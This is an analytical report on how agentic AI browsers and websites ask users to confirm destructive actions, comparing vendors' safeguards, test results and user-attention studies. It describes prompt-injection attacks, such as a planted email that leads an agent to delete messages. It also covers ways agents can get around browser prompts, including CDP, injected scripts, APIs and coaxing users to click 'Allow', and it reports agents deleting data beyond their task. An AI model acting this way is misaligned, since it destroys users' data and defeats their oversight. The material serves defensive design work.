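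3. The agent reads the product pages while a classifier scans them for prompt injection. If the classifier recognises the planted instruction, Chrome prevents the agent from acting on it.
4. If the classifier misses it, the planner may try to add the gift card. The critic should veto this because the user asked only for a T-shirt. If the instruction had pointed to a different shop, a variant of the critic would have checked that site before Chrome opened it.
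5. The planner tries again and adds the T-shirt, which the critic approves.
6. The shop requires a login, and Chrome asks whether Google Password Manager may sign in.
7. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to take over. The user checks the order and presses the buy button.

The same safeguards would help less in Anthropic's inbox test, where the attack stayed within one site and a critic could misclassify the deletions as tidying up. If the classifier also missed the planted email, the user would depend on the confirmation prompt. Deleting messages should count as modifying data, but Google does not list deletion by name.

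Berschadski describes these confirmations more confidently than the help page does. He writes that Chrome "acts as the enforcement mechanism" and requires human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and tells users that they are responsible for its actions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the system sometimes fails to recognise a high-stakes action, but Chrome reliably holds the ones it does recognise.

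### Approving websites and approving actions

A product can ask the user to approve the websites an agent uses, particular actions it takes there, or both. Microsoft's first version for Edge relied heavily on approving websites. *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a default "Balanced Mode", in which the agent could use sites on a list chosen by Microsoft and any others the user approved, and a "Strict Mode", in which the user had to approve every site. A second model checked for signs that the agent had drifted from its task. In Microsoft's example, the agent paused to ask whether to continue to Wikipedia, which seemed unrelated to the request.

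Edge now asks about actions too. According to Microsoft's current help page, its AI assistant, Copilot, will ask for the user's "attention and supervision" when it is about to make a purchase or reservation, send an email, or remove an event from the user's calendar. On banking and email sites, it may ask the user to watch or take control. Watching is a weaker safeguard than confirming, because the user has to notice a mistake and stop the agent in time.

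Microsoft also avoids the need for some confirmations by restricting what the agent can access or do. Copilot can't use saved passwords, autofill data or the browser's wallet. While the agent is clicking or scrolling on a site, Edge suspends any permission the site has to use the camera, microphone or location. The 2025 preview also blocked downloads and stopped the agent from granting new permissions to a site. These limits, unlike prompts that depend on a model detecting danger, can work even if an attacker fully controls the actions the model attempts.

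OpenAI separates approval for websites from approval for actions. Its standalone browser, Atlas, launched in October 2025 and stopped working on 9 August 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since brought Atlas's agent features to a Chrome extension, which also runs in Edge, Brave and Opera. ChatGPT can also use a browser built into its desktop app or one that runs on OpenAI's computers.

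In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users choose whether ChatGPT asks before every new website, only when an address seems unsafe, or never. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises against the last setting and explains that users must still approve important actions on sites they have allowed. ChatGPT asks in the chat before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user financially or legally.

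The ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser supports WebMCP. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists deletions among the actions that need confirmation, along with purchases, messages, changes to account permissions and sharing personal information. ChatGPT also reviews each tool and its inputs before calling it. Under OpenAI's rules, a website's instructions can't authorise a sensitive action, so the planted email's claim that no further confirmation was needed should have no effect.

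Anthropic's extension, now called Claude in Chrome, gives users more control over how often it asks. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude asks before each action in the "Manually approve" mode, although one version of its panel lets the user approve a whole plan instead. In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews its own actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user only when needed. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step. In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions automatically.

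Anthropic prohibits Claude from taking some actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and deleting things permanently, such as by emptying the bin. At launch in 2025, Claude could buy things if the user confirmed. The prohibition would have prevented the deletions in the inbox test if Claude had followed it, but it also means that users have to empty the bin themselves.

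The guide does not state whether software outside the model enforces these prohibitions. The one against completing instructions from emails or web content would be hard to write as a fixed rule, because software would first have to recognise the instruction. The guide also requires Claude to get explicit permission in every mode before entering sensitive information. In "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks Claude's actions, so enforcing that rule may depend on Claude itself.

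### The rules side by side

The table's entries for Perplexity's Comet, Brave and Opera come from *Agentic Browser Security*, a review by the security company Wiz of the safeguards that browser makers had documented by the end of 2025. Those products may have changed since. "Not stated" means that the documentation or review leaves the point unclear.

| Product | What triggers a confirmation | Who displays it | Can the user switch it off? | Fixed in code or left to a model? |
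|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, auto browse | Starting a task, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling, opening sensitive sites. The user takes over for payments | Chrome | Not stated, except by turning off auto browse | Code for the list of sensitive sites; a mixture for other actions |
| Edge, Browse with Copilot | Buying, booking, sending email, deleting a calendar event, visiting a site that seems unrelated | Copilot in Edge | Not stated | A model for unrelated sites in the 2025 preview; not stated for actions |
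| ChatGPT, built-in browser | New websites, purchases, deletions, messages, account permissions, sharing personal data | ChatGPT app | Yes for websites; not stated for actions | Not stated |
| ChatGPT, cloud browser | New websites, actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | ChatGPT, in the chat | Yes for websites; website settings do not affect action approvals | Not stated for actions |
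| ChatGPT, Chrome extension | New websites, browser history, "sensitive actions" | OpenAI's software | Yes for websites; no for history | Code for lists of allowed and blocked sites; not stated for actions |
| Claude in Chrome | Depends on the mode. Claude may not make purchases or permanent deletions | Anthropic's extension or app | Yes for most actions | A model in automatic mode; not stated for prohibited actions |
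| Perplexity Comet, end of 2025 | Actions flagged by a detector | Not stated | Not stated | A model |
| Brave, end of 2025 | Actions flagged by a second model | Not stated | Not stated | A model |
| Opera Neon, end of 2025 | Transactions and downloads | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Comet and Brave asked users to confirm only when a model flagged something, so how often users saw a prompt depended on how readily the model flagged things. Dia, from The Browser Company, instead had users review everything the agent wrote, including forms and drafts. Brave also kept its agent in a separate browser profile with its own cookies, so the agent could not use the user's existing login to a mail service. This would protect the inbox better than most prompts but make the agent less useful.

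The table has no row for Firefox or Safari because Wiz's comparison of seven agentic browsers did not include them. OpenAI's extension is for browsers built on Chromium, so it does not work in either. But people who use Firefox or Safari can open ChatGPT's website and start a task in the cloud browser. The agent then runs on OpenAI's computer, so the user's own browser cannot ask for confirmation before the agent deletes or buys something.

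Only some of these confirmations are browser-mediated consent. Google controls both Chrome and the agent in auto browse, so it can make Chrome hold an action until the user confirms it. With an extension, another company's software determines whether the user is asked. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the permissions that Chrome may request when a user installs the extension, including "Read and change all your data on all websites". Chrome asks for this consent only once, before the user has given the agent any task, and the extension then relies on OpenAI's own confirmations and lists of sites.

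### How well the safeguards work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results for their models, and Anthropic has also measured the effect of extra safeguards around them. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker adapted its prompt injections over 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards therefore added very little to the model's own resistance, but the improved ones stopped most of the remaining attacks.

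The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios against a browser agent running the later Opus 5. That is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios can't rule out rare failures. If 2.3% of real attacks succeeded, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in 20, and these scenarios weren't a random sample. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

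OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker planted instructions in content that OpenAI's models would read. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. OpenAI also found that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

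Having a second model review an agent's actions seems to help weaker models more. Tenten, a developer site, reports OpenAI's test results for unintended behaviour during computer use. When OpenAI added its Auto-Review feature, the rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, the weaker model, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, reductions of about four-fifths and a quarter. Perhaps the mistakes that a strong model still makes are also hard for a reviewing model to spot. If so, always asking the user to confirm deletions may prevent more unwanted ones than adding more models would.

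An agent that resists every prompt injection can still misunderstand the user and delete the wrong folder without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on user confirmations and accidental destruction of data. Tabbit's summary of the tests for the GPT-5.6 models describes how OpenAI checked confirmations for financial transactions and high-risk communications. Another test checked whether a model would overwrite a user's changes. These tests are more relevant to a consent rule than tests of prompt injection, but they measure the model's behavior, not whether people read the question before they approve.

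Google tests Chrome with automatically generated malicious sites and uses the success rate of attacks to check each change to its defences. Parker does not publish those rates or say how often Chrome fails to ask before a purchase or deletion. Microsoft promised in 2025 to report on two of the techniques it was testing in Edge, but gave no results in that announcement. No common test lets users compare the products.

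### Changing browsers, and building websites for all of them

If a user asks an agent to permanently delete all newsletters more than a year old, Claude in Chrome should refuse. ChatGPT's built-in browser should ask before deleting anything, and Chrome is meant to ask because the agent would be modifying the user's data. In Edge, Copilot may ask the user to watch because it is working on an email site, but Microsoft's only example of a deletion that needs the user's attention is deleting a calendar event. Opera's documented pauses at the end of 2025 covered transactions and downloads, but not deletions.

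Someone who has learned from one product that agents always ask before deleting could therefore lose messages in another, even within the same browser. A person can have Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in one Chrome window, each with its own rules for the same mailbox. Google could narrow the differences without a web standard, since extensions have to follow its Chrome Web Store policies. Google (2026) tells agent developers that it may update those policies as agents develop, but it has not committed to a rule on confirmations. Such a rule would also not cover agents that don't use the store.

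The mail service can't see what an agent has already asked the user, and some users may have told Claude to skip all approvals. OpenAI gives websites instructions for allowing its cloud browser, which suggests that they can recognise its traffic, but this doesn't show them what the user agreed to. A cautious mail service would therefore have to assume that the agent hadn't asked the user to confirm.

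A website could not safely rely on the published rules, because browser makers change them without involving websites. An earlier version of Google's help page did not list starting a task among the steps that need confirmation. In January, Gemini required users to press the button themselves when posting to social media, but the current page lists sending communications among the actions Gemini can take once the user confirms.

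## What a browser can enforce and what only a website can

Websites could rely on a consent rule in a web standard more safely than on a company's help page, but only if browsers could enforce the rule against an agent that has gone wrong. The argument that they could runs as follows:

1. The browser stands between the agent and every action the agent takes on a website.
2. Neither the agent nor the page can answer the browser's prompt or fake the user's answer.
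3. Therefore, a manipulated agent can't complete a destructive action unless a person approves it.

The argument depends on the browser being able to recognise a destructive action, which it often can't do without the website's help. Even if it always could, both premises would hold for only some agents.

### Ways around the browser

A browser can hold a tool call until the user consents, because the page's function runs only when the browser runs it. An agent's simulated click also passes through the browser, but the browser lacks information about what the click will do. It could let the click through and hold the network request that the page sends afterwards. But a mail site constantly sends requests to save drafts, fetch new messages and mark old ones as read, and each site writes them in its own format. Some sites also wait a few seconds before sending the request so that the user can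 undo a mistake, and by then the browser may have trouble connecting the request with the agent's click.

Some agents can act on a page without clicking anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in a page, even inside a frame from another origin. Code in the page can send the mail service the same request as the delete button. Chrome could hold requests from scripts that extensions add to pages, but ad blockers and password managers also add scripts, and Chrome can't reliably tell which extensions take instructions from a model.

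A separate program can also control the browser. Developers use a debugging interface, the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), to make Chrome open pages, click, type and run code during tests. An agent can use the same commands.

James Garbutt, an individual participant in the WebMCP group, raised this problem in December 2025. According to W3C's minutes, he said an agent can already inject a script into a page and do as much damage as a tool could. Walderman agreed that someone could write a malicious agent that works over CDP, but said the aim was to protect people who use a regular browser, and that the browser could mediate for "the vast majority of people". Garbutt replied that the people at risk need not be developers. They might install a community-built MCP server whose code was not malicious but could still do something destructive. Walderman called this a valid concern and accepted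 that there would always be "some sort of escape hatch".

Walderman's reply is a good reason to have a safeguard that some people can bypass, but it assumes that most people will keep using agents in ordinary browsers, and neither participant offered figures on this. Legitimate users also run agents outside the browser. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox was her own, and it ran terminal commands. A strict browser rule could also encourage agent developers to use the debugging interface, where agents could finish more tasks because they would never have to stop for a prompt.

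An agent may not need a browser, because many services have an API, an interface through which other programs can use them. On the consent screen for the broadest access to Gmail, Google asks whether a program may "read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". Once the user agrees, an agent can delete messages by sending requests straight to Google, without going through a browser. In a discussion recorded in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Liad Yosef treated this as a separate use case from WebMCP, since agents that work without a visible page don't have to go through the web.

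The browser can therefore reliably enforce consent only for an agent that has no other way to reach the service. A company can build such an agent by giving it only the browser's tools. If the agent also has a terminal or a direct connection to the mailbox, it may try another route after a refusal in the browser, even if nobody has attacked it.

### Who can answer the prompt

An agent treats a confirmation dialog drawn by the website like any other part of the page. Suppose it has clicked "Delete all" and the mail site asks "Are you sure?" The agent reads the question, decides that deletion fits its task and clicks "Yes". If a planted email has convinced it that the user wants the messages gone, it will probably confirm the deletion for the same reason. Some sites make people type the name of what they are deleting, which slows down a person in a hurry, but an agent can copy the name from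 the page.

User activation doesn't reliably distinguish an agent's click from the user's. Under the HTML standard, only events that the browser marks as trusted can create activation. If an agent's script calls a button's `click()` method, the browser marks the event as untrusted and records no activation, but the button's code still runs, so a deletion can go ahead. If the agent sends the click through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the browser trusts it and counts it as activation, as it would a person's click. CDP also has an option to run a script as if the user had started it.

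Browser makers could stop agents' clicks from creating activation, but agents would then have trouble with legitimate tasks that need it, such as opening a payment window. Agents could also still click an ordinary delete button, which works without activation.

Moving the confirmation out of the page is safer, but the browser also has to stop the agent from answering it. When a page calls JavaScript's `confirm()` function, the browser draws a box with its own "OK" and "Cancel" buttons. The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) has a command that accepts this box and another that grants a site permissions without asking the user. Developers need both to test websites automatically. A browser enforcing consent for agents would have to block such commands for its new prompt, or refuse to let the action proceed while another program controls the browser.

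Agents that operate the whole computer are harder to stop this way. They look at the screen and move the pointer, so they can click a button in the browser's own confirmation window as easily as one on the page. The browser could ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or an approval on the user's phone, but few people would want to do that for every newsletter.

A page can draw a convincing copy of the browser's prompt, but clicking the copy approves nothing, because the browser never receives an answer. A manipulated agent could do more harm by talking to the user. It could write in its side panel that the browser is about to ask about a routine clean-up, and tell the user to press "Allow". The user would still have to approve the action, but on the advice of the software that the prompt is supposed to check.

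Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that relying on users' attention will work, but they also recommend that browser makers reserve some sensitive actions for real users, for example through a secure interface. These positions are compatible because a prompt that the agent can't answer gives the user a chance to stop the agent, whether or not the user takes it.

### How well browsers separate agents from pages

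A browser's prompt is only as trustworthy as the barriers between web pages, the agent and the browser's own interface. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested those barriers in seven agentic browsers by giving each agent the same kinds of tasks on specially built websites. The agents in Chrome, Comet, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode could read embedded frames from other origins, while those in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read embedded frames.

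The researchers completed an attack only on Atlas, where a page used the agent to get data from another origin. The other three products with access to frames met the technical conditions for such an attack, but their models refused the test's simple instructions. For these products, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, and newer models resist injection much better, so the results are a poor guide to today's risk. They are still useful evidence about design. The researchers often couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined, and only inability would satisfy a rule requiring enforcement by the browser.

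*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes similar weaknesses in several products. The company did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. Its researchers got agents to leak data from sites where the user was signed in. They recommend extending the same-origin policy to agents. Under that rule, an agent that had read from one site could send requests only to that site, and an agent that had read from several sites could send none.

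That rule would stop many leaks, but it would also prevent ordinary tasks such as comparing two shops and buying from the cheaper one. It would not stop an attack within a single site, as in Anthropic's inbox test. A browser would need both a consent prompt and an origin limit because they guard against different failures.

In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues assumed a worse situation, in which an attacker had already exploited a browser flaw to take over the process that displays a malicious page. Browsers run this process separately so that a break-in doesn't spread to other sites. The researchers examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, and in all nine the attacker could use the agent to get past that separation. One cause was that the software didn't check whether instructions to the agent had come from the user.

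This assumption is demanding but not far-fetched. Between 2023 and 2025, Chrome averaged at least one reported flaw of the necessary kind every two months. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on Chromium's security fixes, which leaves their users exposed for longer.

The same weakness could affect consent. If the user's "yes" reached the agent through a channel that didn't check the sender, a compromised page could send one itself. A standard could require approval to come from the browser's own protected process. It would be harder to give the same assurance for an extension's prompt, although Lee and colleagues did not test Anthropic's or OpenAI's extension.

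So the argument's conclusion holds when an agent can act only through the browser, the browser recognises the action, and only the user can let it proceed. Even then, the browser controls the request but not all of its effects. For example, an agent might set up a mail filter that deletes all future messages from the user's landlord. The mail service would carry out those deletions later, after the agent had finished and the browser was closed.

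### What the server can do

Whether an agent clicks a button, calls a tool, injects a script or uses the API, the mail service's server receives the deletion request and can carry it out or refuse it. The service can check how many messages the request covers, whether it will keep copies, and whether this user has ever deleted a thousand messages at once. In an August 2026 court filing quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon made a broader version of this argument, describing website owners as "best positioned" to guard against rogue actions by agents.

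A server can require users to confirm their identity again before a sensitive action. GitHub, which stores software projects, does this for some actions, but then doesn't ask again for about two hours. During that time, an agent can take those actions without the user confirming again.

The method of confirmation also matters, because a code sent by email won't stop an agent that already has access to the user's mailbox. A password isn't entirely safe either, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome and Atlas's agent mode could read text in a password field even when the page showed only dots. A passkey is stronger because it requires the user to be present, though an ordinary passkey prompt doesn't show which action the user is approving.

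A server can also delay an action. Amazon's cloud service makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key, because any data locked with that key would become unreadable. A delay can work even if the server doesn't detect the agent and the user isn't paying attention when it acts, as long as the user finds out before the delay ends. An agent with access to the user's mailbox might archive the warning, so the service should also send it somewhere else, such as the user's phone. Delays suit deletions and account closures, but they make little sense for sending an urgent email or booking the last seat on a train.

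Finally, the server can refuse some requests. It might reject a request to delete more than a few hundred messages at a time, or allow permanent deletion only from the account's settings page, not through the API.

Many websites will have none of these checks, because someone has to build and maintain them, and a hairdresser with an online booking page may not employ a developer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner make a similar point about ceLLMate, a research system in which web developers write rules for agents and software in the browser enforces them. The rules have to be correct, and writing them burdens the developers.

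Websites also differ in how much they lose when an agent makes a mistake. A bank may have to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, whereas a shop keeps the money from an unwanted order unless the customer returns it. The best safeguards are therefore likely to appear on websites that already lose money from mistakes.

The strongest reason for a platform rule is that it could protect people on sites whose owners have done nothing. But those owners are unlikely to label their tools, so a rule that relied on labels would miss the sites where people most need protection.

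### Can a website tell that an agent is acting?

If a site could recognise agents, it could apply its extra checks only to them. WebMCP provides one signal, a value called `agentInvoked`, which the page's code can read when an agent uses WebMCP to submit a form that the site has offered as a tool. The code can then, for example, show a review screen before it sends the order.

The signal covers very little, because an agent that fills in the same form by actuation doesn't set it. Developers also seem to strongly prefer JavaScript tools to form-based ones. Farolino told the TAG in August 2026 that pages in Chrome's public trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based tools about 20,000 times, according to W3C TAG. A page can register its tools every time it loads, so these figures don't show how many websites use each kind.

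A call to a JavaScript tool shows that software is involved, but not that the software is an AI agent, because the draft also allows assistive technology, such as a screen reader, to call tools. Farolino added that a debugging program could make the browser call the tool, and that WebMCP can't verify whether a human is in control.

The value of `agentInvoked` also exists only in the page, so the server doesn't receive it unless the page's code sends it. An agent that can run JavaScript in the page could change it. A site can reasonably add a check when the value is true, but removing a check when it is false would mean trusting any agent that went undetected.

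### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Agents could identify themselves to websites through the user-agent string, a short text that every browser sends to name itself. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use this string to show when the agent in its Comet browser was active. A shop could then ask for an extra confirmation, but it could also turn the agent away, which gives the agent's maker a reason not to identify it.

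Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier to Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" and a danger to user choice (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025).

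Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) held for the Ninth Circuit on 4 August 2026 that it was the user, with the agent as a tool. The court relied on a description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which Mozilla had joined. According to the brief, the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never do so directly.

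The court also thought Amazon had little evidence that Comet put its store at risk. Only one of the security problems Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, so Smith's opinion doesn't settle who pays when an agent orders or cancels the wrong thing. The court also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

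Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then turned to contract law, and on 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It had just begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it still showed Muse's users a warning. Amazon can evidently detect some agents that don't identify themselves, though a small website probably couldn't.

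Agent makers will be reluctant to send the signal as long as it can lead to either a safety check or a ban. A website that only wants to prevent accidents could instead ask for a signed confirmation that a person has approved that specific deletion. If browsers supplied this confirmation for deletions by both people and agents, the site wouldn't need to know which had pressed the button.

### Which layer should solve the problem?

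In early August 2026, some of WebMCP's developers met members of the TAG to discuss the proposal. Farolino said work on a threat model had shown that many of the dangers came from agents using the web in general. An agent can type someone's social security number into a pizza shop's ordinary form, whether or not the shop offers any tools. If reviewers tied those dangers to WebMCP and the proposal was abandoned, the dangers would remain. Farolino argued that no interface available to a page's JavaScript could stop Claude from reading a user's email and entering personal information on the wrong site, so that problem had to be solved at another layer.

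Matthew Atkinson, one of the TAG's reviewers, accepted that agents already carry these risks. But adopting WebMCP would build support for agents into the web platform, and he thought a new feature should improve on the status quo. Adopting it with the security and privacy problems still unresolved would, in his view, mean "we've made the situation worse". He saw this as a fundamental difference of perspective.

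Sarah Drasner, who supported the proposal, answered that it wasn't feasible to wait for a complete solution because agents were already operating websites. She wanted the group to compare the risks with and without WebMCP. Lola Odelola, who chaired the discussion, sided with Atkinson and said that W3C shouldn't standardise a practice just because the industry had adopted it.

Farolino is right that an interface for pages can't control an agent that has other ways to act. The ways around the browser described above would all exist without WebMCP. But a web standard can also set requirements for browsers, as the permission standards do, and the browser is one of the other layers where a solution could go.

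Drasner's comparison has mixed implications for destructive actions. Farolino cited studies by independent developers in which agents were more accurate and four to five times faster with WebMCP than with actuation. A manipulated agent would also be faster and more accurate, and could empty a mailbox with one call instead of a series of clicks that it might get wrong. But the call also names the action, so the browser can hold it for the user's approval. Atkinson's warning is justified if browsers adopt WebMCP tools without being required to hold such calls. With that requirement, deleting mail through a tool could be safer than letting an agent click through the page, as it can today.

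## How often to ask: attention, delegation and undo

A browser can hold a deletion until the user clicks "Allow", but this doesn't protect users who click without reading. People become more likely to do that as prompts multiply, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. In the minutes of W3C's November 2025 session *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, one participant calls it "the single biggest problem" with keeping a human in the loop. However, a browser that asks less often may not ask about the one action that mattered.

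### What people do with browser prompts

The best figures on ordinary permission prompts come from Google. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop copies of Chrome. Across the four most common requests (notifications, location, microphone and camera), people ignored 42.7% of prompts, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%.

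Approval rates varied widely with the type of request and with whether people had just used the page. When people had not interacted with the page in the previous five seconds, they allowed only 10.4% of notification requests but 66.8% of camera requests. They allowed 27.4% of location requests after a recent interaction, compared with 9.0% without one. Harbach also questioned 25,706 people just after they had responded to a prompt, and most gave at least one rational reason for their decision. People seem to think about a prompt when they see prompts only occasionally and understand what the prompt is about.

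It is less clear whether users would think as carefully about an agent's requests as about a website's. Harbach counted only about four prompts per 1,000 page loads, and an agent could easily ask more often. Users also have more reason to say yes to their own agent, because ignoring it leaves a job they asked for unfinished, whereas they lose little by ignoring a website that wants to send notifications.

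*Shhh...be Quiet!* (Bilogrevic et al., 2021) reported that notifications accounted for 74% of Chrome's permission prompts, although desktop users granted only 10% of those requests. Chrome tried a quieter, less intrusive prompt on the sites with the lowest grant rates and for users who had refused three requests in a row. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach et al., 2024) reported that this cut the average denial rate by 30% and the grant rate by only 5%. A website can usually carry on while a quiet prompt waits beside the address bar, but an agent that needs permission to delete something can't finish the job until the user responds.

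*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises older studies in which few people read or understood the permissions that Android apps requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But research on security warnings also shows that a warning's design strongly affects how well it works.

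### What people approve for agents

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is what we would expect from fatigue.

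The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a command is harder to judge than a question like "Delete 340 messages?" Anthropic also ran the study to support its plan to make "auto mode", in which a model reviews each action in the user's place, the default for many customers. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a browser prompt, but the decline during a session is still a reason for concern.

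*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever code the script contains.

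Two studies come closer to what a browser might ask ordinary users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

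Hossain and colleagues tested how much the wording of a prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from a prompt about the final step that anything is wrong.

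Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave only a short description of the action. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details of the call, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. In a fourth version, the prompt stated the combined consequence of those steps, and volunteers approved 24.2%. The last drop may be due to chance, but the difference between the shortest and fullest prompts is large. Approval of legitimate requests fell only slightly between those two prompts, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

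A browser rule that showed only the tool's name and its inputs would resemble the second version. To do better, the browser would need the user's original request and a record of what the agent had done since.

People are much worse at noticing problems when nothing prompts them to look. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did ordinary work with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased participants' trust in the agent, because participants took the warnings as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

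### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent carries out 1,000 tasks for a user, about a year's worth at three a day. Each task involves five write actions, and five of the resulting 5,000 actions are harmful.

Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a year, five of them harmful. If the browser asks every time, the user gets about 14 prompts a day. A tired user who notices 20% of harmful actions will stop one of the five. If the browser asks only about the 5% of actions that it flags as risky, the user gets 250 prompts a year, or about five a week. If those include four of the harmful actions, and the less tired user notices 80% of them, the user stops about three.

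The table changes one assumption at a time. The first four rows use invented rates of noticing, and the last two use rates from the studies above.

| When the browser asks | Prompts | Harmful actions shown | Share the user notices | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 5,000 | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Flagged 5%, good flagging | 250 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Flagged 5%, poor flagging | 250 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
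| Random 5% | 250 | 0.25 on average | 80% | 0.2 |
| Flagged 5%, good flagging, attention as in Yan's study | 250 | 4 | 54% | 2.2 |
| Flagged 5%, good flagging, attention as early in Anthropic's sessions | 250 | 4 | 17% | 0.7 |

When flagging is poor, an attentive user who sees only the flagged prompts stops fewer harmful actions than a tired user who sees every prompt. At these rates, asking less often becomes safer only when the flagged prompts include at least two of the five harmful actions.

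It may be possible to flag tools accurately when developers describe them honestly. Yan had a language model classify tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, then simulated rules that blocked whole categories, such as deletion. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions.

The assumption that fewer prompts will make people notice 80% of the harm is harder to defend. In another version of Yan's simulated day, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than participants who were asked about every action.

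Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study came close to 80% with the fullest prompt, but half of the requests they judged were unsafe. In the worked example, only about one flagged prompt in 60 is harmful, and people may stop looking carefully when problems are that rare.

A model could also block actions itself. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding human review to the model's would have helped very little. This weakens the case for relying on users to catch what models miss, at least when a prompt shows a technical command.

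### Approving a task instead of each action

With a task-scoped grant, the user approves the whole job once, within limits. For example, a grant to tidy an inbox might allow the agent, for the next hour, to archive newsletters more than a year old but not to delete anything permanently. Signed payment mandates apply the same idea to purchases.

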